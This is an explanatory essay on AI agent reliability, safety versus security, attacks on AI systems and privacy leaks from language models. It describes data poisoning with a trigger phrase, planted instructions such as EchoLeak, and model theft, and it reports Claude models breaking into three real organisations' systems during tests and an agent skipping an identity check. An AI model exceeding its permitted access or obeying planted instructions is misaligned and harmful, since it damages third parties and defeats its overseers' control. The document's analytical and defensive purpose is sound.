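| Consistency | Actions (two measures) | similarity between runs in the mix of actions, and in their order | mix steadier than order |
| Consistency | Resources | how little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs | highly variable, especially on GAIA |
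| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 | near the maximum |
| Robustness | Environment | the same, with changed data formats | near the maximum |
| Robustness | Wording | the same, with rewritten tasks | modest gains, large differences between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | clear improvement |
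| Predictability | Discrimination | how often the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure | better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome | better mainly on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | clear improvement |
| Safety | Severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations | most violations low to moderate |

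Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. If it instead reports 95% for every success and 30% for every failure, its calibration score falls from 1 to about 0.88, because the true success rates for those two groups are 100% and 0%. Yet a clinic could now catch every error by sending all tasks with confidence below 50% to a doctor. The Brier score, scaled here so that higher is better, rises from 0.79 to 0.97 because it also measures discrimination.

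### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

The formula for outcome consistency can give different scores to agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always completes the same eight of ten tasks and an agent that completes each task 80% of the time both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first is more consistent.

For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on eight tasks and 0 on the other two:

(2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its consistency is 1

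For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.8 on every task:

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the steady agent because its owners can find the tasks it fails and either fix the failures or give those tasks to a person. If the clinic learned that its assistant always mishandled two medicines, it could send cases involving those two to a doctor and let the assistant handle the rest without error.

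But the steady agent is safer only if somebody finds those two medicines. Until then, patients who take them get the wrong prescription every month. The erratic agent's errors are easier to catch while it is working, because running each request twice can reveal them, whereas the steady agent would make the same error both times. If the erratic agent's two runs are independent, both will be right 64% of the time, one will be wrong 32% and both will be wrong 4%. By sending every disagreement to a doctor, the clinic could cut the errors that reach patients from 20% to at most 4%.

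An agent can also score high on consistency while performing badly. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, and an agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0. This may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability in the study, since some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

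### Two agents that score 0.99 for safety

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by subtracting the expected severity of violations from 1. They count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts.

Suppose one agent commits a violation of full severity in 1% of tasks, and another commits a violation of quarter severity in 4%:

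1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

In 10,000 tasks, one agent might delete 100 customer databases while the other puts 400 files in the wrong folder. Few businesses would consider them equally safe, but multiplying likelihood by severity can give them the same score. This is a familiar problem with the method, and the scale makes it worse because no violation can score above 1, however many people it harms.

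Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide the danger further. An agent whose safety score fell from 1 to 0.9 would keep the same average if its consistency score rose by the same amount. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude safety from their overall reliability score and treat it as a constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a decline in it. The two agents that both score 0.99 would still look the same, and to tell them apart a buyer has to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

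Checking compliance also reveals dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In one example, an airline's agent skips the identity check because a caller already knows the booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but a thief who guessed a reference could avoid the check in the same way.

### What improved in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's airline tasks allow fewer actions and leave less room for variation.

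Calibration and compliance improved most. Newer models were less overconfident, especially Anthropic's, and the newest leading models broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund. The improvements suggest that developers trained for calibration and compliance, but the companies don't disclose enough to confirm it.

Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Most models were robust to timeouts and changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when a user merely rephrased a request.

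Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, improved on τ-bench but remained weak. For most models, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence did little better than keeping answers at random. Discrimination matters more for safety than the average level of confidence. A hospital that lets an agent act alone when its confidence is high needs that confidence to be lower when the agent is wrong.

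The study supports the conclusion that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, at least on these tasks. Its sample of airline tasks is small, and the researchers used one agent design per set of tasks, so another design might have produced different scores. They used a language model to judge violations, and it makes mistakes. Keeping randomness low may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues studied natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

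They argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including the Replit deletion. That is plausible, but they only matched the measures to known failures and did not test the systems involved. A test for severe errors would have caught the deletion only if it had given the agent a chance to delete something important.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times without tools. The newest models in the study date from May 2026, and later ones do considerably better on simple tasks.

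The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four questions. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The actual average is much higher because the leading models' errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady agent, since it gets nearly all of its failed questions wrong on every attempt. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

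Models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they had little trouble with the other three. This makes adding a backup, a traditional safety measure, less effective. Two relief valves are much safer than one because they usually stick for different reasons, but a second AI model may misread the same picture as the first. If a clinic used one model to check another's count of tablets in a photograph, both models could give the same wrong number.

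Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its score on the strict measure rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. About 40% of the failed cases were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. An accuracy test gives the trivial error of miscounting coffee mugs by one the same weight as miscounting ampoules of morphine by one, which could be fatal.

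These figures exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues did not have the same people answer each question four times, so the study does not show whether people would have been more consistent than the models.

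The way Kelly and colleagues score refusals fits Leveson's distinction. They count a refusal as a failure because the questions are harmless and a good model should answer them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Those refusals made the model less reliable, but a refusal usually puts the person asking in less danger than a wrong answer would.

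### Guessing

A model that lacks the answer to a question can fail safely by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The test also produces an index from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals.

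The best scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The model that was most consistent on Humanity's First Exam guessed more than ten times as often as Argon.

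A more accurate model can give more wrong answers than a less accurate one if it guesses more often when it doesn't know. Suppose a pharmacist asks two models 1,000 questions about drug interactions. The first answers 700 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, which produces 177 wrong answers. The second answers only 600 correctly but guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest, which produces 44. A pharmacist who trusted every answer would be better off with the second model, provided they could look up the questions it declined.

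However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the test, 1%, belonged to a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model with little knowledge can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question. Even declining is safe only if the user has another source of advice.

### When safety depends on reliability

The danger of a failure depends largely on what happens next, so an unreliable system can still be safe if stopping is harmless and someone else can take over. If the clinic's assistant cannot process a request for acne cream, the patient can wait for a doctor. An assistant that sent half of these requests to a doctor would be unreliable by most standards, but it would put few people at risk as long as the doctor had time for them.

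Reliability becomes necessary for safety when stopping is itself dangerous. A program that controls a ventilator cannot safely stop, and a patient who has run out of insulin cannot wait for help. Reliability is also necessary when a system's job is to protect people. A smoke alarm that fails in one fire out of ten is unsafe because it is unreliable. Reliability matters more, too, when nobody checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

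Fail-safe designs reduce the need for reliability but don't remove it. The assistant can fail safely on an unusual request only if part of the system detects that the request is unusual. That part has to work almost every time, including when a patient misspells a medicine or describes symptoms in slang, but the rest can then be less reliable. Robustness is also necessary, because the assistant has to either handle unfamiliar conditions well or detect them and stop.

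Even a perfectly reliable and robust system can be unsafe, because engineers measure both properties against a required performance, and that requirement may overlook a harm or even demand one. A program that writes convincing scam messages can be accurate, consistent and unaffected by its user's typing errors. The clinic's assistant can renew a woman's tablets correctly for two years, however she words her messages, without anyone checking her pulse. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

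Reliability testing can't replace a safety assessment, even if "cause no unacceptable harm" is added to every list of requirements. That addition would make a perfectly reliable system safe by definition, but before testers could measure its reliability, they would have to decide which harms were unacceptable and work out how the system might cause them, including through the other programs and people it works with. Leveson therefore recommends starting with the hazards of the whole system and tracing them back to the behaviour of its parts. Engineers who did this at the clinic would learn which parts needed to be highly reliable, and might also learn that someone needed to take the patients' pulses.

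## Whether security is part of safety

Some engineers count protection against attackers as part of safety, while others treat it as a separate subject called security. Reliability tests mostly use ordinary requests and chance faults, but an attacker looks for a request that makes the system fail and then repeats it. Suppose one wording in a million makes the clinic's assistant ignore its limit on sedatives. The clinic handles 120,000 renewals a year, so honest patients would use that wording by accident about once in eight years, but someone who has found it can use it every day.

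### Accident or attack

Safety and security are usually distinguished by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against "intentional attacks" on a system's data, algorithms or operations, which preserves the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore involves something worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness that the adversary can exploit. Habli's distinction between a safety accident and a security event is also based on intent.

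Lin and colleagues show why the cause matters by comparing two ways of protecting a message. Suppose the assistant sends the pharmacy a dose of 5 mg with a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message with a public formula. If electrical noise turns the 5 into a 9, the pharmacy's computer recalculates the checksum, finds that it doesn't match and rejects the message. But a thief who makes the same change can attach a new checksum that matches, so the pharmacy accepts the message. To detect the thief's change, the clinic needs a code calculated from both the message and a secret key that only the clinic and the pharmacy hold.

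*Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) gives a more general reason for the distinction. Designers expect bad weather and human error to stay within certain limits, but an intelligent adversary deliberately goes outside those limits. Adversaries also make a clean record weaker evidence, because the record is useful only if later renewals resemble earlier ones. Attackers can make sure they don't, for example by copying a trick that worked on another clinic last week.

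Intent can be hard to establish, however. If a pharmacist finds that the dose table lists 10 mg where the guideline gives 5 mg, it may take weeks to learn whether a clerk mistyped the dose or an intruder changed it. The clinic has to correct the entry and warn patients before it can classify the event as an accident or an attack.

### Which way the harm travels

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, instead distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, as is traditional for critical systems such as flight controls. In their definition, safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, makes the same distinction and points out that one event can involve harm in both directions. For example, a cyberattack may damage a medical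 device, which then gives a patient the wrong dose. Safety features can also let attackers in, as when engineers add an emergency password so they can always repair a machine.

The words were causing trouble long before chatbots. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found inconsistent and overlapping uses of "safety" and "security" in power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications. Their framework combines both dividing lines, and its name stands for System–Environment and Malicious–Accidental. The clinic offers an example of each combination:

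| Event | By intent | By direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk mistypes a dose and a patient faints | safety | safety |
| A patient lies to get extra sedatives and takes an overdose | security | safety |
| A burst pipe floods the clinic's server | safety | security |
| An intruder copies the language model | security | security |

The patient who lies is deliberately misusing the assistant, so this is a security matter if the line is drawn by intent. If the line is drawn by the direction of harm, it is a safety matter, because the assistant is undamaged and the harm falls on the person who takes the tablets. If the patient had used trick wording to override the assistant's rules, one could argue that the patient first corrupted the system and the system then harmed the patient. On that argument, the direction of harm would make the case a matter of both security and safety.

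The definitions by Lin and colleagues also fail to cover some deliberate misuse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and uses it to defraud pensioners. The harm is intended, so it falls outside their definition of safety. But nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so it also falls outside their definition of security. In their examples, they count intentional misuse, such as generating disinformation, under security. This fits their distinction between intended and unintended harm, but it uses "security" more broadly than their definition does.

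The network equipment company Cisco distinguishes security from safety in a way that is closer to the direction of harm. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and safety as helping to ensure that they behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". By this definition, a program that can't explain its decisions falls short on safety even if it harms nobody. Chang and colleagues also put accountability under security. AI agents act with permissions that people have given them, so somebody has to be able to trace and control what they do. Cisco covers security and safety together because one attack can involve both, for example when a planted instruction gets past a filter for harmful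 content and also extracts secret data.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats security as part of safety, counting security failures as one cause of safety harms alongside unintentional ones such as two agents failing to coordinate. This fits the engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which does not depend on who causes the harm. An assurance that an assistant is safe as long as nobody attacks it would be of little use for a service on the open internet.

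But some security failures cause no harm in the sense that safety engineers use the word. If a competitor copies the clinic's language model to study how it works, the developer loses a trade secret, but the patients are in no more danger than before. Security is therefore only partly a matter of safety. The overlap is large for a system that controls brakes or doses, and small for one whose main value is commercial.

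### What attackers do to AI systems

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI, defines the main attacks that exploit how models are trained and how they process inputs. These attacks differ in which of confidentiality, integrity and availability they compromise.

| Attack | How it works | What it mainly breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered input | a small change to an input makes the system behave very differently | integrity |
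| Poisoned training data | the attacker changes the data from which a model learns | integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Planted instruction | the attacker hides commands in a document or web page that the system will read | integrity, and often confidentiality |
| Theft of a model | the attacker copies the model's parameters, or imitates the model from its answers | confidentiality |
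| Theft of data | the attacker reconstructs training data from the model's outputs | confidentiality |

Poisoning can be hard to detect with accuracy tests. Suppose the clinic trains its assistant on past renewals, and somebody slips in a few hundred false records in which every request that mentions a "holiday supply" gets a triple dose. The assistant may learn this rule along with the correct ones. It would then score as well as before on any test that doesn't include the phrase.

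Thieves can steal from a model without access to its files by sending it 50,000 questions through its normal interface and training their own model on the replies. This theft wouldn't appear in a log of downloads, though a sudden surge of questions from one account might reveal it.

A planted instruction can cause several kinds of damage in sequence. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft has since patched in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Obeying a stranger's email is a failure of integrity, and releasing the data is a failure of confidentiality, and also of privacy if the data describe a person.

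Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe damage to a system, whatever caused it. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a clerk's typing error damages the integrity of a dose table as much as an intruder's change does. Similarly, a burst pipe can make a server as unavailable as an attacker can. The draft defines cybersecurity separately, and only that definition is limited to malicious acts.

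### The worst input within a limit

Ordinary accuracy is an average. If *x* is an input drawn at random from normal use, *y* is the correct answer and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, then

accuracy = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*]

Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst input within a stated limit. Researchers usually let the attacker add a change δ to the input, provided that its size, written ‖δ‖, is no greater than some limit ε:

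robust accuracy = P[*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if no permitted change to it makes the model give a wrong answer. Leaving the input unchanged is permitted, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy.

An assistant's robust accuracy can be much lower than its average accuracy. Suppose testers take 1,000 requests and word each one 50 ways without changing its meaning. The assistant handles 49,000 of the 50,000 versions correctly, an average of 98%. If all 1,000 errors are on the same 20 requests, an attacker who can choose the wording defeats the assistant only on those 20, so its robust accuracy is also 98%. If instead every request has exactly one version that fails, the attacker can defeat the assistant on every request, and its robust accuracy is zero even though its average is still 98%.

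Small changes to a picture can have large effects because an attacker can coordinate them. Imagine a simple program that reads a photograph of a tablet with 10,000 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It reports a 5 mg tablet if the total is positive and a 10 mg tablet if it is negative. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the total by about 0.01, since most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push in the same direction:

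10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

That is 100 times the typical effect of noise of the same size, and a person would hardly notice a change that small on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for neural networks in 2014, although real networks are more complicated than a single sum.

A claim of adversarial robustness means little unless it comes with a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. A program that withstands any change of up to 0.01 per pixel may still fail if someone puts a sticker on the tablet in the picture. Text has no obvious measure of how large a change is, because deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that should produce a different answer.

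Testing can also only set an upper limit on a model's robustness. If the best attack the testers know succeeds on 30% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack might bring it down to 20%. Guaranteeing a minimum requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input will cause an error, which is difficult for large models. Developers can make a model more robust by training it on altered inputs, though this sometimes lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones.

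### Recovery

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in its draft that prevention will sometimes fail, and does not promise protection "against all possible attacks". It sorts defences into measures that prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it, and control its consequences so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. Most of these contribute to the system's resilience. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want analysts of AI to study possible recovery, before and after a situation escalates, as well as the final loss.

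Recovery can be worth more than extra prevention. Suppose intruders manage to alter the clinic's dose table twice a year, and 20 patients get a wrong dose on each day that the change goes unnoticed. If the clinic takes 30 days to notice, there are

2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 wrong doses a year

Better passwords that stop one of the two intrusions would cut this to 600. A nightly check that compares the table with a protected copy and restores any altered entry would cut it to 40, even if both intrusions succeeded. The check works only if the intruder cannot also change the protected copy.

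Some damage cannot be reversed. A clinic can restore an altered table or a crashed server from a backup, but it can't make a stolen file secret again, so confidentiality depends much more on prevention. Nor can it undo a double dose that patients have already taken. Damage from poisoned training data can be reversed, but not always from a backup. The developer can go back to an earlier version of the model if it predates the false records, but otherwise has to find the records and train the model again.

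Recovery measures usually work whatever caused the failure. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* describes a railway that ran no trains for a day because it had lost the computer system that updates train and staff schedules. Stopping the trains was safe, but the railway was not resilient. A simplified paper timetable might have kept some trains running. It would have been just as useful after a cyberattack as after a software fault, so a safety team and a security team could both sensibly pay for it.

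### Two paragraphs of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates accidents from attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the Act's wording with machine-learning terminology. They conclude that Article 15(4), on errors, faults and inconsistencies, largely covers non-adversarial robustness, and that Article 15(5), on attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses, covers adversarial robustness. A diagnostic program that makes mistakes because a hospital's new X-ray machine produces slightly different images would fall under Article 15(4), while Article 15(5) would cover somebody altering the images to mislead the program.

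Nolte and colleagues find that EU law does not apply this distinction consistently. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts accidental causes as cyberthreats too. A certificate under that law can nevertheless serve as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it. One of the AI Act's explanatory recitals puts resistance to attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness", apparently following the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Another recital, on the most powerful general-purpose models, lists "accidental model leakage" under cybersecurity. Those models have to meet a cybersecurity requirement but no explicit robustness requirement.

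The two paragraphs also seem to set different standards. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have set the higher standard for errors because providers have more control over them. One could argue that attacks need the higher standard, since an attacker will look for whatever weakness the lower one allows.

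Researchers often measure robustness as the fall in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs, so the result depends on how they measure accuracy. When patients reword their requests, the assistant's overall accuracy might fall by only one percentage point while its success rate with patients who need a doctor falls from 80% to 60%. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the measure that gives the best result.

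The Act refers to "AI-specific vulnerabilities" without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness is specific to AI if replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people would remove it. Instructions planted in a letter are an AI-specific weakness by this test, because a system that renews tablets by fixed rules wouldn't act on them. An administrator's stolen password is not, because it would still let an attacker in after the model was replaced.

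The 2026 draft standard from CEN-CENELEC addresses some of Nolte and colleagues' complaints. They found the Act's term "model flaws" vague, and the draft defines a model flaw as an exploitable weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation. They also noted that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while the draft includes organisational ones. They place jailbreaks, in which someone talks a model out of its safety rules, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. But the draft does not clearly settle how to treat jailbreaks by authorised users, because a patient with a valid account who jailbreaks a model to get sedatives does not seem to be an "unauthorised third party".

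### Break-ins without a human attacker

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to TechSpot, the company found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find hidden text. They were given no targets outside the exercise and were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access.

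The models were in fact online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public versions, as is normal in such tests. The same post mentions a separate case, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

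The three break-ins are hard to classify by intent. The testers wanted an attack only on a practice target, and nobody wished the three organisations harm, but the models did set out to break into something. If a program's pursuit of a goal counts as intent, the break-ins were attacks and belong to security. Otherwise they were accidents and belong to safety. Lin and colleagues' definition of security requires "adversarial actors", but they don't say whether an AI system can be one.

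Separating safety from security by the direction of harm gives a clearer answer once we specify whose system we mean. The break-ins were a safety failure for Anthropic, because the harm came from its models, and a security failure for the three organisations, because the harm came from outside. Both descriptions are correct, and they help identify what each party had to repair. Anthropic had to contain its models better, while the organisations had to close the holes through which the models entered. NIST's wording also fits this case, because it describes security as preventing unauthorised access and doesn't mention intent.

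Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and also acknowledged that its models were not "perfectly aligned", according to TechSpot. An aligned model pursues what its developers intend. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In an assessment that month, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff so that METR could conduct its own investigation.

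This division is sensible because the problems under each heading need a different fix. A correctly configured test environment would have prevented these particular break-ins, even with reckless models. Even in the faulty environment, more cautious models might have stopped when they noticed that the computers were real.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute,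 a British research body, criticised the decision to exclude bias.

"Security" has a third meaning here, the protection of a country and its people from enemies and criminals. An AI system can help someone make a nerve agent without any breach of its own confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is clearly a safety problem if problems are classified by the direction of harm, since the harm travels from the system to the world, but it is a security problem if they are classified by intent, as the government says. Zhao cites the renaming as evidence that the English words "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable, but it is equally good evidence that people may mean different things by "security".

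In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, leaving both "safety" and "security" out of the name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had been justified in the name of national security, and said they would no longer hold innovators back. The centre was still to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, much like its British counterpart.

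Both governments thus narrowed the list of harms when they renamed their institutes. This was a greater loss for people who consider an unfair loan decision a safety problem than for people who worry about epidemics. But a name is weak evidence of what an institute does. The tests it runs and publishes would be much better evidence of whether its work has changed.

### One word for both

Many languages use one everyday word for both safety and security. Spiekermann, an information systems scholar, lists *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. The Chinese word is *anquan*, and Zhao, of Wuhan University, argues that having a single word has become a problem for engineers. The name of the research field "safety-security co-assurance" translates as roughly "*anquan*-*anquan* joint assurance".

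Zhao's main example is a safety case for a self-driving car, in which engineers claim to have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by getting past the check on software updates and installing one that changes what the car's sensors treat as an obstacle. If the documents describe this only as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete. They may not think to ask for a description of likely attackers or for proof that the update check works.

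The example also supports a middle position on whether security is part of safety. Zhao quotes the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", from a 2013 paper by Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, and reads it as a statement about evidence. A security hole can defeat an argument that a car is safe, so the safety case has to address it, but finding the hole still takes different methods and experts. Zhao also cites work by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who propose keeping safety and security teams fairly independent, with information exchanged at set points.

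Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from public protection and diplomacy, for security. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, and authors would add the new term beside the official one. Zhao accepts that established usage is the strongest objection, and that *anbao* will disappear if people don't find it useful.

Zhao supports the proposal with examples like the car but does not measure how often the shared word leads reviewers to miss an attack. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of Chinese engineers the same safety case, written with *anquan* throughout for one group and with both words for the other, and counting how many in each group ask about the software updates.

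## Whether privacy is part of safety

A secure system can violate a patient's privacy by working out something the patient never told it. Suppose a 19-year-old woman stops renewing her acne tablets, which can harm an unborn baby, and asks her clinic's assistant whether her hay-fever medicine is safe in pregnancy. The assistant infers that she is pregnant and adds folic acid to the suggestions in her family's shared account, where her father sees it. She has lost control over who knows about her pregnancy, even though nobody broke into the system and the clinic had permission to hold every fact the assistant used.

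### Data security, data protection and privacy

Data security guards data against unauthorised access and attack, while privacy includes a person's control over what others know or infer about them. Data protection requires whoever holds personal data to use it lawfully and for limited purposes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes security one duty among several. Article 32 requires organisations to secure personal data, while Article 6 requires them to have a lawful reason for using it. A hospital that sold patient records without a lawful reason, but sent them over an encrypted line, could comply with Article 32 and still break Article 6. Even a lawful use can reveal something that a patient never meant to tell anyone.

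According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. This is why permission to read information does not include permission to share it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer.

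### Repeating the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it learns some passages well enough to reproduce them. If a training document contains "for refunds, write to" followed by somebody's address, a model given those words may produce the address.

Sometimes no such opening is needed. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the energy company Enron's emails, which were in its training data. The researchers checked each address against those emails because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address.

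A real address in a model's output may be poor evidence of memorisation if the address is so common that the model would produce it after any text. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) controlled for this with 500 documents from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, each containing an email address or telephone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number, sampled 32 continuations, and then repeated the test with text from an unrelated document. A leak counted only if the model produced the exact address or number after the original text and not after the unrelated text. By this standard, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The smallest Pythia model tested leaked 5.6%.

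*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found a similar rate with a different method. Counting only the model's most likely continuation, it found that Pythia-6.9B repeated verbatim 13.6% of 483 pieces of personal information.

Researchers use Pythia because its training data are public, so they can check what it memorised. Its memorisation rates may not apply to commercial models, whose developers filter data and block some outputs, but those safeguards are incomplete. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering varying amounts of copyrighted text from four commercial models. The harm varies from leak to leak. Many of the addresses in Pythia's training data were already on public web pages, and a programmer who published one there is harmed much less than a patient whose number came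 from a medical letter.

### Whether a record was in the training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on the blood tests of people with cancer. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's test was in the training data learns that the neighbour had cancer, even if the model never reveals any of the record. This attack, called membership inference, works because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. The attacker submits the neighbour's test and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models.

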